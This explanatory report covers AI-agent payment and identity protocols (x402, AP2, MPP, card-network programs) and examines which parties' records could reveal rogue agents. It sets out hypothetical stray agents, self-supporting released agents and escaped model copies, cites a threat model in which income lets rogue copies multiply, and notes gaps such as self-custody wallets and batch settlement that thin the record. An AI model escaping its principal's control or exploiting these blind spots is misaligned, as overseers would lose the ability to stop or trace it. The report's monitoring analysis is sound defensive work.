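# Agent payment protocols and agent identity schemes as places to observe rogue AI agents

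## What are agent payment and identity systems, and why look for rogue agents there?

Agent payment protocols are shared technical rules that let AI agents pay for things over the internet. Agent identity schemes are rules that let an agent show a website which agent it is or whom it acts for. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that acts over many steps, for example by buying things or sending requests. Its principal is the person or firm that it acts for and that is responsible for it. Coinbase, Google, Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and Stripe all launched such systems in 2025. The companies that run these systems are their operators.

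Ordinary online payment assumes that a person fills a cart, types in a card number and clicks "Pay" (Allen, Whiteside and colleagues at the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*). An agent can go through the same steps, but the user may have to hand over a password, and the shop cannot reliably check what the user wanted. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that writes login standards, gives both problems as reasons for its work on agents. Shops' bot filters can also turn away an agent that a real customer sent. And an agent cannot easily get a bank account without a human's help, which The Block's *What is Coinbase's x402 protocol?* describes as one of the obstacles that Coinbase set out to remove.

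The same systems may also help reveal rogue agents. If an AI agent running with no responsible person or firm behind it paid for what it used, a company or public ledger would hold a record of the payment. An observation point is a place where some party routinely records agent activity and could notice a rogue agent. How useful these systems are as observation points depends on what they record, who holds the records, and whether a rogue agent would use them at all.

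### Paying, proving permission, proving identity

The new systems move money, prove that a user authorized a purchase, and prove which agent is making a request. Each of these jobs leaves a different record, often held by different parties, so it is useful to separate them, though company announcements tend not to.

x402 is a system for moving money. Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025), in *Introducing x402*, present it as a way for websites to charge agents directly: the site answers a request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment attached. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that had lain nearly unused in the web's basic protocol. Allen and colleagues stress that the buyer needs no account, no subscription and no API key (the password-like code that a service issues to a registered customer). That is the attraction for developers. It also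 means that a bare x402 payment can go through without anyone having asked who is paying or who approved it.

Card companies also move money for agents, using adapted card numbers. Mastercard (2025) introduced agentic tokens, substitute card numbers that an agent can use and that are linked to a cardholder's account. Stripe, a payments company, issues a similar token for purchases inside ChatGPT and limits each one to a single merchant and cart total.

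Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles permission for purchases made by agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a pair of running shoes for under $100 this week, but won't be there to approve the purchase. Under AP2, the user signs a mandate beforehand that records what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and the final order must carry an authorization that fits the mandate. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as settling who may do what, on whose behalf and within which limits. AP2 leaves the transfer itself to other systems, and its documentation includes one sample where the agent pays by card and another where it pays through x402.

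Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly about identity. An agent using it adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, and the merchant can check that signature against a registered key. According to Visa (2025), the signed message indicates that a trusted agent wants to look at or buy a particular product. It also carries data on whether the merchant already knows the customer, and it can carry payment details. Visa developed the protocol with Cloudflare, and its stated purpose is to help merchants tell approved agents from "malicious automation and rogue bots". Visa uses "rogue" more loosely than this report does, since the term can include unwelcome bots that have a principal, such as one that scrapes prices for a competitor.

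Some systems do more than one job. Mastercard's program covers both identity and payment, because it requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay. But an agent can also use one system without the others. It can make an x402 purchase without a mandate or a registered identity, and it can sign its requests to a shop without buying anything.

### The launches, and the move to standards bodies

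The five systems that matter most here all appeared within six months of one another.

| Date | System | Launched by | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Agent Pay | Mastercard | Moving money by card, for registered agents |
| 6 May 2025 | x402 | Coinbase | Moving money, at first in stablecoins |
| 16 September 2025 | AP2 | Google | Proving that a user authorized a purchase |
| 29 September 2025 | Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout and payment inside ChatGPT |
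| 14 October 2025 | Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Proving which agent is calling |

Companies behind different protocols worked together from the start. Coinbase was among Google's partners on the day AP2 came out (Weiss, 2025, *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*), and Visa was already working with Coinbase to make Visa's own protocol compatible with x402.

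Launch dates are a poor guide to how much these systems are used. *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) explains that when OpenAI opened checkout in ChatGPT, users had to confirm each step before it happened, so a principal was present at the moment of payment. According to *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026), the research firm Forrester held in late 2025 that agentic payments did not yet exist, because people were still making the decisions and agents were mostly helping them search. Visa's announcement cites a rise of more than 4,700% in a year in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites, but that figure counts visits, not purchases.

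Forrester's judgment is now about a year old, and it fits shopping better than it fits software that buys from other software. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) extended its program to automatic payments as small as a fraction of a cent, by card or stablecoin. In its example, an entrepreneur opening a flower shop asks an agent to put the shop online. The agent buys the domain name, hosting and images from separate suppliers, within a budget, without checking with her before each purchase.

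Coinbase and Google have handed their protocols to standards bodies. On 2 April 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects, announced that it would house x402, which Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe had first developed, in a new x402 Foundation. On 14 July, the Linux Foundation (2026) said that Coinbase had completed the handover and that the new foundation was operating with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google and Amazon Web Services. By then, it described x402 as covering payment by card as well as by stablecoin. EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* reports that PayPal joined in November.

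Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which announced the contribution on 28 April 2026. At the same time, Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google for proving to banks and merchants what a user approved. Neither is a finished FIDO standard. A working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is reviewing and developing both, and a separate group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents should identify themselves.

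Even after these moves, payment records stay with the companies that process the payments and, where an agent pays in stablecoins, on a blockchain. The two standards bodies maintain the specifications, so they can influence which details a payment message must contain and therefore what anyone can look up later. Since the card networks, Google and Coinbase all have seats, companies whose main concerns are fraud, disputes and sales will largely make that choice.

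New standards and proposals also cover steps before and after payment. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), which Google, Shopify and several retailers steer, covers every stage of a purchase, from finding a product to returning it. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes a proposal for how personal agents sign in to businesses. An agent can start as a guest, and payment might be added later.

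### Wallets, stablecoins and customer checks

When someone pays by card, a bank knows who the cardholder is, and the bank, the card network and the merchant each keep some record of the sale.

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, so that no single party can quietly change an old entry. Anyone can read the entries on a public blockchain. A stablecoin is a digital token on such a ledger whose issuer aims to hold it at the value of a currency. The most important stablecoin for x402 is USDC, which is issued by the company Circle and worth one US dollar. Small payments became practical when fees fell. Reppel and colleagues put the cost of a transaction at about one cent on newer networks such as Base.

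A wallet holds a secret key rather than the money itself, and anyone who has the key can sign transfers from the matching address on the ledger. A program can generate a new key instantly and without permission. Cloudflare's public demonstration of x402 creates a new wallet containing play money each time a visitor opens the page, and a developer can set the agent to pay with or without a person's confirmation. If the wallet is hosted, a company manages the keys and so has some relationship with a customer. Only the user has the keys to a self-custody wallet, and there may be no company that knows who the user is.

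The resulting blockchain record lists the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time, and anyone can read it for as long as the ledger lasts. It does not include a name or indicate whether a person or a program held the key.

Financial firms link names to accounts through "know your customer" (KYC) checks. Before a bank opens an account, it must establish who the customer is, typically from an identity document and an address. Companies that exchange ordinary money for stablecoins commonly face similar duties. But a KYC check covers only the firm's own customer at the time of the check. Once a customer has bought USDC, they can send it to an address whose holder nobody has checked.

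### Three kinds of rogue agent, and their need for money

A rogue agent is one that acts outside the control of any principal, or against its principal's instructions. The term covers very different situations, and a payment record that exposes one kind of rogue agent may be useless for detecting another. The examples below are invented to clarify the terms.

The florist tells her agent to stop spending at $200, but it keeps buying advertising and extra hosting with her card while running on her computer. This makes it a stray agent, which is a rogue agent that still runs on its principal's accounts and machines.

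A released agent is one that a person deliberately sets running with its own money and no further supervision. A hobbyist might give an agent a wallet with $50 in it, tell it to support itself by selling birthday poems, and never look at it again. The agent would then be running as the hobbyist intended, but with no one in charge of it.

An escaped copy is a copy of a model running on machines that neither its developer nor any other principal controls. For example, a travel agency's booking assistant might copy its underlying model to a rented server that nobody at the agency ordered or can log in to. If the agency switched off its own assistant, the copy would keep running.

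These agents differ a good deal in how much they need money. A stray agent may need none of its own, because its principal already pays for the model and the machine and is billed for whatever the agent buys. A released agent starts with some money and has to earn more before that runs out. An escaped copy is in the hardest position because it has to find computing power from the moment it starts, and large AI models run on specialised chips that are expensive to buy and that owners rent out by the hour. If it cannot run a model itself, it needs paid access to somebody else's. It will probably also need accounts with hosting companies and other services, many of which cost money or require a card.

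Coinbase's list of intended uses for x402 resembles a list of those needs. Reppel and colleagues put "Autonomous Cloud Compute" first, with agents renting computing power and paying for each use of a model. They name one supplier, Hyperbolic, where agents pay for each job on its chips. They had customers' agents in mind, but a seller that requires only a valid payment has no obvious way to tell a customer's agent from an escaped copy.

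METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a threat model in 2024 in which income and computing power are steps toward a large population of rogue agents. On that view, money lets one escaped copy become many, so it would be useful to watch for the stage when a rogue agent starts to earn and spend. But the agent might not spend through x402 or a card network. It could instead steal computing power or find a person willing to pay on its behalf.

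### Two tests for an observation point

A payment or identity system is of much use for noticing rogue agents only if a record exists and someone could tell from it that no principal is behind what the agent is doing.

The florist's case easily passes the first test, because her bank has a record of every purchase her stray agent made on the account in her name. It does much worse on the second, because a purchase she forbade looks the same on the statement as one she asked for. She could tell them apart, but the bank probably couldn't without her instructions. AP2's mandates might help, since they put her limits into a signed record that others can check.

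An escaped copy that pays from a self-custody wallet also leaves a record, and this one is public. But a person who values privacy, or a company's well-supervised agent, could leave the same entry. There is also no one like the florist to notice a wrong bill.

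## What can be seen when an agent pays through x402?

An x402 payment normally involves a buyer, a seller and a facilitator, which is a service that checks the buyer's signed payment and submits it to a blockchain for the seller. Each receives different information. Anyone can read the blockchain entry, but it contains much less about what the agent was doing than the messages sent to the seller and the facilitator do.

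### One payment of 0.001 USDC

Suppose the florist's agent looks up today's wholesale price of roses from a data service that charges 0.001 USDC (a tenth of a cent) per lookup. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a payment of this size to explain how x402 works. The amounts and times below come from that paper, but the rose example is invented.

The agent asks the data service's server for the price, as a web browser would. The server replies with status code 402 and its terms, which include the amount, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay. The reply also gives the web address of the item for sale (the "resource" in x402) and sometimes a short description.

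The agent's software then fills in and signs a transfer authorization. Its format comes from EIP-3009, a standard that lets a token owner approve a transfer with a signature and have someone else submit it. The table shows the seller's main terms and all six fields that the agent signs, using the names from the current version of x402.

| Message | Field | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
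| Seller's terms | `payTo` | The data service's wallet address | Who should receive the money |
| Seller's terms | `amount` | 1000 | The price, in millionths of a USDC |
| Seller's terms | `resource` | The web address of the rose price | What is for sale |
| Agent's authorization | `from` | The agent's wallet address | Who pays |
| Agent's authorization | `to` | The data service's wallet address | Who receives |
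| Agent's authorization | `value` | 1000 | How much |
| Agent's authorization | `validAfter` | 19 January 2026, 16:49:46 UTC | When the permission starts |
| Agent's authorization | `validBefore` | 19 January 2026, 16:51:32 UTC | When it ends, 106 seconds later |
| Agent's authorization | `nonce` | A long random number | Stops anyone using the permission twice |

The agent repeats its request with the signed authorization attached. The seller's server forwards the authorization and its own terms to the facilitator in a "verify" call. According to the x402 specification, the facilitator then checks that the signature is valid, that the wallet holds enough money, that the amount covers the price, that the authorization is within its valid time period, that the details match the seller's terms, and that a simulated transfer succeeds. These checks test whether the payment will go through and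 do not identify who is paying.

No money has moved yet. If the payment passes verification, the server prepares the rose price and resends the same information in a "settle" call. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the network fee and returns the transaction's identifier. The server then delivers the rose price to the agent. Some sellers deliver as soon as the verify call succeeds. On Solana, one of the two main blockchains for x402, the agent signs a complete transaction instead of an authorization, but the same parties take part.

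Wang and colleagues compare the two calls to a card payment, where the bank first places a hold on the money and the merchant collects it later. But an x402 transfer is effectively irreversible, while a cardholder can dispute a charge. If the florist's stray agent spent her money by card, she could complain to her bank, which would have a reason to look at the purchase. She could also ask the seller to refund an x402 payment, but the payment system would have no record of her complaint.

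Refused payments leave traces too. When a wallet has too little money, the facilitator gives the seller that reason and can include the wallet's address. Nothing appears on the blockchain, because the facilitator never submits a transfer. So a facilitator could notice repeated attempts to pay from a wallet that has run out of money. The wallet might belong to a released agent that has failed to support itself, or to a business that forgot to top it up.

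### Who learns what

The six fields that the agent signs do not include the resource. The blockchain shows the florist's purchase only as a transfer of 0.001 USDC between two addresses. But the seller's server normally sends the facilitator the resource's web address along with the payment, so the facilitator can record which wallet paid for which page.

The latest version of x402 makes that slightly less certain. The resource's address used to be part of the payment terms, but version 2 moves it into a separate object, according to x402's *TypeScript v2 Changelog*. The payment message may omit that object. Sellers who want to be found have a reason to include it, because Coinbase needs the address to list their services in the Bazaar, its public catalog of things to buy through x402. The agent's signature does not cover the address, so it cannot prove that the agent requested that resource.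 A facilitator relies on the seller for that.

A facilitator also serves many sellers. If one wallet bought hosting from one company, model access from another and a domain name from a third, each company would know about its own sale. A facilitator that handled all three sales could see them together and use the resource addresses to tell what kind of thing was bought in each. The blockchain shows payments through every facilitator, so it covers more of the wallet's spending, but in less detail.

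The facilitator has little direct contact with the agent. The seller's server makes the verify and settle calls, and according to Coinbase's *Verify payment* reference, it identifies itself with an API key from the seller's Coinbase account. Fireblocks, which runs another facilitator, describes the same arrangement in its *x402 protocol reference*. Each call therefore comes from the seller's internet address, so the facilitator would have to ask the seller where the agent was running.

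An agent looking for something to buy may contact a facilitator directly. But Coinbase lets anyone search the Bazaar without an API key, so an agent can search without revealing an account or a wallet.

| Party | What it can see | What it does not get from the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The request and its contents, the internet address it came from, the payer's wallet address, the amount and time | The wallet's dealings with other sellers, unless it looks them up on the blockchain |
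| Facilitator | Both wallet addresses, the amount and time, usually the resource's address, refused payments, and the seller's account | The agent's internet address and what the seller delivered |
| Public blockchain | Both wallet addresses, the amount and time, and the address that submitted the transfer | The resource, refused payments and any names |
| Stablecoin issuer | The same public entries, plus the names of customers who deal with it directly | The resource |
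| Hosted-wallet provider | The customer's account, and the recipient and amount in each transfer it signs | The resource, unless its software also handles the web request |
| Web infrastructure firm | The request, the internet address it came from and the attached payment, if they pass through its machines | The wallet's activity on sites it does not serve |

Web infrastructure firms belong in this table because many sellers' traffic passes through them. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Agentic Payments*, describes how a seller can charge for pages and files by putting a proxy in front of them. The proxy is a program on Cloudflare's machines that receives requests before the seller's server does. BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) has also connected its systems to x402. A proxy that collects payment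 has to read both the request and the payment message. A firm that runs one could link a wallet to an internet address across all the sites that use its proxy, which a facilitator cannot do from its own records. Whether the firm could still make that link later depends on what it and the seller log.

The same company can fill more than one row of the table. A seller can run its own facilitator, and then no outside facilitator learns about the sale. Coinbase can be both the facilitator and the provider of the agent's hosted wallet. It would then have the resource's address from the seller and the customer's account from the wallet, and could connect a purchase to a customer by joining the two sets of records.

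Outsiders can sometimes work out what a wallet bought. The Bazaar lets anyone look up a seller's payment address and see the resources it sells and their prices. If the data service lists only one item at 0.001 USDC, a payment of that size to its address is probably for that item. This works less well for a seller with twenty items at the same price, and not at all for an unlisted seller.

Applications can also have short codes added to a payment's public blockchain entry, according to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* page. These optional codes identify the application and other software involved in the payment, but not the person or firm using that software. An investigator who found a code could ask the application's developer which customer had made the payment.

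### What Coinbase logs and keeps

For each resource in the Bazaar, Coinbase publishes the number of calls and the number of different payers over the past 30 days, and the time of the last call. Coinbase's *Configure discovery with the CDP SDK* adds that the company recalculates its measures of reach, volume and recency every six hours. To count different payers, Coinbase must keep some link between wallets and the resources they paid for over about 30 days. It also charges sellers per blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 each month, so it must count transactions by seller.

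The company also checks the addresses in a payment and declines the payment if any of them is sanctioned or high-risk. It therefore already examines payers' wallets, though not to find rogue agents.

How long Coinbase keeps the detailed records is less clear. Its *Global Privacy Policy* (2025), which also covers its developer platform, sets no fixed period. Under it, Coinbase keeps personal information for as long as necessary to provide its services, meet legal duties or protect its own or others' interests. A copy dated 28 May 2026 on ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, has the same retention rule.

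The policy is written for people who visit Coinbase's services or sign up for them. A seller with an API key has signed up, but an agent with a self-custody wallet may have done neither, because its payment reaches Coinbase through the seller. The policy is therefore a poor guide to how long Coinbase keeps the combination of wallet address and resource address, which is the most useful data it has for noticing a rogue agent. The facilitator's documentation does not give a retention period either.

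Other facilitators may keep more or less data than Coinbase does. Coinbase's *FAQ* says anyone can run a facilitator, and Coinbase expects some businesses to run private ones with their own customer checks. Wang and colleagues found that many facilitators' code is closed and outsiders can reach them only through their public interfaces. An outside researcher can test which payments such a facilitator accepts, but cannot see what it stores.

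### What x402 does not ask

x402 has no field for the model that runs an agent, for the agent's principal or for the purpose of a purchase. It doesn't even have a field for whether the payer is an agent. The specification defines the client, its word for the buyer's side, as "any application or agent" that asks for a resource. Coinbase likewise offers x402 for buyers who are humans and buyers who are machines. A person who unlocks an article and an agent that buys a rose price send the same kinds of messages.

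This weakens statistics that treat every x402 payment as the work of an agent. Dune, a company that organises blockchain data for analysts, describes one such dataset in *Agentic Payments*. Each row gives the payer, the recipient, the amount, the time and any facilitator. Dune finds x402 payments by looking for known facilitators' addresses and typical transfer patterns, and it classifies them with high confidence as commerce between businesses. But this method identifies only the payment system, so the dataset would also include the payment by the person who unlocked the article. It could also miss a payment through a facilitator that Dune has not yet identified, even though the transfer itself is public.

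Sellers can ask for more than the basic protocol requires. x402 has an optional sign-in feature that lets a buyer prove it controls a wallet, and optional signed receipts that record what the two sides agreed. Sign-in would let the data service recognise the florist's agent when it came back, and a receipt could show what the agent had bought. Neither would show the service who was responsible for the agent.

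Sellers may learn the most from the service itself. A company that sells access to an AI model receives the buyer's prompts, which could show that the buyer is an agent and perhaps what it is trying to do. A company that rents out chips may be able to tell that a customer is running a large model. The seller of rose prices would learn almost nothing of this kind. If an escaped copy needs to buy computing power, and the seller looks for such signs, the seller could be a better observation point than the payment system.

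### Hosted and self-custody wallets

A payment is most likely to be traceable to a principal when it comes from a hosted wallet, because the company that manages the key has a customer for that wallet.

Coinbase's hosted wallets show how much this can vary. In the basic arrangement, a developer opens a project on Coinbase's platform and creates wallets within it. Coinbase generates and uses each private key inside a protected part of a computer, where neither Coinbase nor the developer can read it, so Coinbase calls the product "non-custodial". The wallets still count as hosted here because signatures go through Coinbase's service and Coinbase can connect each one to the developer's project. The developer can set rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients, and Coinbase refuses to sign a transfer that breaks them.

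The developer may not be the principal, however. A company might build a shopping app in which each user has a wallet. Coinbase lets these users authorize the developer to sign for them until a set time, and either side can withdraw the permission early. The records show which user gave permission, in which project, and when it ended. If the app's agent tried to sign after that, Coinbase would refuse. The attempt could mean that the agent had strayed, or only that somebody forgot to renew the permission.

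Even then, Coinbase may know the user only as an account in somebody else's app. To fill that gap, it offers developers a service, released as a public beta, that checks their users' identities and screens them against sanctions lists. Coinbase also knows the customer behind an agent that works through a person's own Coinbase account. Since June 2026, users of Claude and ChatGPT have been able to connect to Coinbase by logging in, according to its *Changelog*.

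A self-custody wallet has no such customer file. Coinbase's FAQ lists wallets made with free software alongside its own as suitable for agents. The seller and the facilitator receive the same kind of wallet address either way, and they can't tell from the x402 message whether a company could link that address to a name. The wallet's first deposit may be traceable to an exchange that checked its customer's identity, but that customer may not be the wallet's holder.

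If the florist's stray agent pays from a hosted wallet, the provider may be able to contact the florist and ask whether she wanted the purchase. If the hobbyist put $50 into a self-custody wallet for the poem-selling agent, nobody in the payment chain would normally have the hobbyist's contact details. An escaped copy with a self-custody wallet has no rightful customer to find. If it used somebody else's hosted wallet, the provider's records would lead to the account's owner, who could report the problem. But the provider would be wrong to treat the owner as the agent's principal.

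### Batch settlement

Everything so far assumes one blockchain transfer for each purchase. Since May 2026, x402 has also had a way to combine many purchases. Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* that it was added because an agent may make thousands of very small purchases as it works, and a blockchain fee on each would be too expensive.

With batch settlement, the agent deposits money once, then sends the seller a signed voucher with each purchase for the total it owes so far. Suppose the florist's agent deposits 1 USDC in an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money under fixed rules. It sends a voucher for 0.001 USDC with its first lookup, 0.002 USDC with its second, and 0.5 USDC with its 500th. The seller can then claim 0.5 USDC from the contract, have it sent to its own wallet, and return the other 0.5 USDC to the agent.

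Batching would replace 500 individually timestamped payments on the blockchain with the deposit and a few later transactions to claim the money, pay the seller and refund the rest. The seller can also claim from several buyers at once, and the sample settings in x402's *Batch Settlement* guide allow up to 100 claims in one batch. Since the contract must track how much of each deposit the seller has claimed, the total for each buyer should still be public, though the number and timing of the purchases are not.

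The settings determine how much detail remains. In the sample settings, the seller claims once a minute, so 500 lookups spread over several hours would still leave a rough timeline. The agent's software normally deposits five times the maximum price of one request whenever it needs more money, so a deposit appears on the blockchain every few purchases. A business that wants lower fees has a reason to make larger deposits and claim less often, which would make the public record less detailed.

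The facilitator may also see less detail. Whiteside and colleagues describe sellers checking vouchers themselves, with a quick calculation that doesn't involve consulting the blockchain. A facilitator that only submits the deposits and claims would not receive a separate message about each purchase. Coinbase also offers to check vouchers for sellers for free, and it could still see individual purchases from sellers who use that service.

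Even the seller's payment records may contain little detail, because each new voucher replaces the one before and the software needs to store only the latest for the seller to collect payment. To reconstruct the 500 lookups, an investigator would probably need the seller's web server logs, if the seller had kept them.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, normally sees only what anyone can read on the blockchain about an x402 payment. It sees more when the payment goes through Gateway, a Circle service that collects signed x402 payments and settles them on the blockchain in bulk. Gateway works out the net amount each participant owes or is due and moves only that amount. Circle receives each signed authorization, while the public sees only the combined result.

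Batching suits software that makes many small purchases, as an agent running on its own probably would. A person who buys one article gains little from it. As batching spreads, the public record could therefore become least detailed for the payments most likely to come from agents, which would make rogue agents harder to find.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) is a similar system from Stripe and Tempo Labs, the company behind the Tempo blockchain. It also starts with a 402 reply from the seller. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes three messages, which are a challenge with the seller's terms, a credential from the buyer, and a receipt. MPP can also tie a credential to a particular request. If a seller uses this option, its records can connect a payment to a purchase more firmly than x402's six signed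 fields do.

MPP keeps these messages separate from the method of payment. According to Cloudflare, an agent can pay by card through Stripe, in stablecoins, or in bitcoin over Lightning, a network for quick payments that do not each appear on the public Bitcoin ledger. Who can see a purchase therefore depends on how the agent pays. If the florist's agent pays by card, Stripe and the bank have records and the bank knows who she is, but the public can't see the purchase. If it pays in stablecoins on Tempo, the payment is recorded publicly, but no bank has to know who paid.

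A stablecoin payment on Tempo is either a "charge" or part of a "session". A charge is a single payment with its own blockchain entry. A session works much like x402's batch settlement. The buyer puts money into escrow, the seller keeps count of what the buyer uses, and the blockchain records only the session's opening and later settlements. Dune's dataset includes both forms but not MPP card or Lightning payments, and it cannot show the separate purchases within a session.

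x402 is moving in the same direction. Its specification now has room for ordinary currencies and bank transfer networks as well as stablecoins. A payment over such a network could start with the same 402 reply as the purchase of the rose price and leave no public entry at all. A bank would then have the record, along with the name of the account holder.

An agent can also move between the two systems, because software written for MPP can pay existing x402 sellers without changes. An investigator who followed only one system might see a wallet stop making payments and not know that the agent using it had switched to paying by card.

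## What do Google's AP2 and the card networks' programs record?

An x402 payment shows which wallet paid, but not whether anyone approved the purchase. AP2 and the card networks' programs record that approval, and the card programs also link it to a cardholder whom a bank already knows.

AP2 and the card networks' programs involve two kinds of company that x402 does not. An agent provider offers a shopping agent to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A credential provider stores a user's payment methods and supplies one for a purchase, much like a phone's wallet app.

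### AP2's mandates in the first version and in version 0.2

AP2 began in September 2025 with three mandates. When the user was present to approve a purchase, the merchant created a cart mandate listing the exact products, price, delivery address and payment method. The merchant signed it as a promise to fill the order. The user then signed it, typically with a key stored in their device's hardware.

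A user who was going to be away signed an intent mandate in advance instead. It set out what the agent could buy, which payment methods it could use and when the permission ran out. It also held a "prompt playback", the agent's plain-language summary of what the user had asked for. The merchant received this mandate and could bring the user back if the mandate was too vague to act on. A separate payment mandate showed the card network and the card's issuing bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

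Google announced version 0.2 of AP2 together with the protocol's move to the FIDO Alliance. This version specifies in detail how an agent buys while the user is away, which the first version had mostly left for later. It has two mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain goods, and a payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor that the agent may pay for them.

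Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before there is an order, and a closed one approves a particular order or payment. The user signs the closed mandates if present. If the user will be absent, they sign only the open ones, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates contain the public half of that key, so a program without the private half can't use them.

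| Version | Mandate | Who signs | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cart | Merchant, then user | The final order and payment method | Merchant |
| 0.1 | Intent | User | Shopping limits, expiry time, summary of the request | Merchant |
| 0.1 | Payment | User | Whether an agent took part and whether the user was present | Card network and issuing bank |
| 0.2 | Open checkout | User, or the agent provider for the user | Allowed items and sellers, the agent's public key, expiry time | Merchant |
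| 0.2 | Closed checkout | User (or provider) if present, agent if the user is absent | The order as the merchant signed it | Merchant |
| 0.2 | Open payment | User, or the agent provider for the user | Allowed amounts, sellers and payment methods, the agent's public key, expiry time | Credential provider, network, merchant's processor |
| 0.2 | Closed payment | User (or provider) if present, agent if the user is absent | Seller, amount, payment method, link to the order | Credential provider, network, merchant's processor |

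The version 0.2 mandates have no field for the prompt playback. Their limits are lists of items, sellers, amounts and dates, which ordinary software can check without interpreting a sentence. This makes it easier to prove that an agent broke a limit. But a later reader of the record learns less about what the user wanted, and an agent can ignore the user's wishes without breaking any limit.

### A pair of shoes for at most $200

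Suppose the florist wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in size 9 and will pay up to $200, but expects to be busy with a wedding when the sneakers go on sale. The shoes, amounts and times in this example come from sample mandates in AP2's documentation, and the florist is added.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of these shoes from one named seller. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to the same seller. Both expire after an hour.
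2. An approval screen shows the florist these limits. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen has both mandates signed. She can now leave.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $199. The merchant signs an order with the item, price, shipping terms and return terms, and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199 and sends it to the credential provider with the open one. The credential provider compares the two and issues a payment token.
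5. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and sends it to the merchant with the open one and the token. The merchant checks that the order fits the florist's limits on items and sellers.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order and charges the card. The merchant and the processor each send back a signed receipt.

In the samples, the agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates begin, and the closed checkout mandate six seconds later.

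AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. The approval screen and every check on a mandate must therefore run on ordinary software, not on an AI model. If the agent tried to pay an unauthorized $249, the credential provider would have to refuse and return a signed receipt with an error. That receipt would be good evidence that the agent had tried to exceed its authority.

A refusal would be weaker evidence of a rogue agent. An $8 delivery charge on the $199 shoes would also break the $200 limit, and many refusals will probably have causes like that. AP2 lets the merchant or the credential provider answer with an "unresolved constraint" error, and its *Flow Examples* shows how the error brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

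Under AP2, error receipts go to the agent. The florist would learn of a refused purchase if her agent or its provider told her, but AP2 has no separate step for the merchant to tell her. A rogue agent could make several failed attempts while she was at the wedding, and the companies that refused the purchases would know more about those attempts than she did.

AP2 also allows standing permissions. The florist could let her agent spend up to $1,000 on flowers in monthly payments over a year. To enforce that budget, the credential provider has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent under the mandate, which gives the provider a history of the agent's payments rather than a record of a single purchase.

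### Who can put the record together?

The merchant in this example knows that the florist's agent bought gold sneakers. The credential provider and the card network know the seller, the amount and the card, but not what was bought, because the payment mandate contains only a hash of the order. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document changes even slightly. If the merchant later produces the order, the bank can check that it matches the hash, but the bank can't recover the order from the hash alone. AP2 also requires merchants to use a type of signature that includes a random element, so nobody can identify the order by hashing likely purchases until one matches.

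The agent holds both halves of the record, so its provider may have them too, if it keeps them. In a dispute, the merchant and the payment companies can combine the halves. AP2 does not set how long anyone must keep the records or how one party should request them from another. Its specification notes that an automated way to fetch a checkout mandate, using the hash as the search key, would be useful. Until someone builds one, a bank that notices a strange series of agent payments would have to ask each merchant what the agent bought.

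Many purchases by agents may produce no mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has an optional extension for AP2, which is active only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. UCP (2026) specifies that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* places purchases that users fully delegate to agents in "the near future", and its sample agents for developers use simulated payment companies.

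### Whose approval does a signature prove?

The open mandates in the gold sneakers sample were signed with the agent provider's key, and none of the sample mandates carries the shopper's own signature.

AP2 lets a merchant or credential provider either require a key that belongs to the user or keep a list of agent providers it trusts to vouch for a user's approval. If the agent provider signs with its own key, the signature proves that the provider vouched for the florist's approval. If the provider's software recorded an approval she never gave, the mandate would still pass every check and the merchant would see nothing wrong. The evidence of the mistake would be in the agent provider's own logs.

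A key on the florist's phone would be better evidence only if someone could connect it to her. The first version of AP2 did not specify how merchants should get users' public keys or why they should trust those keys, but suggested that banks, card networks or governments could vouch for them. Verifiable Intent, the framework that Mastercard developed with Google, addresses part of this problem. According to Kaushik, it links a user to a key, often one protected by the user's device, and attaches a signed statement of what the agent may do. Banks, networks and merchants can each check the statement without access to a company's private logs, and each sees only the part it needs. Verifiable Intent does not depend on AP2, so a card network could use it for purchases made through other protocols.

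### How an agent gets a card: Visa Intelligent Commerce

For card payments, the bank that issued the card can vouch for the user. Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's program for agent payments, checks both the company that offers the agent and the person whose card the agent will use.

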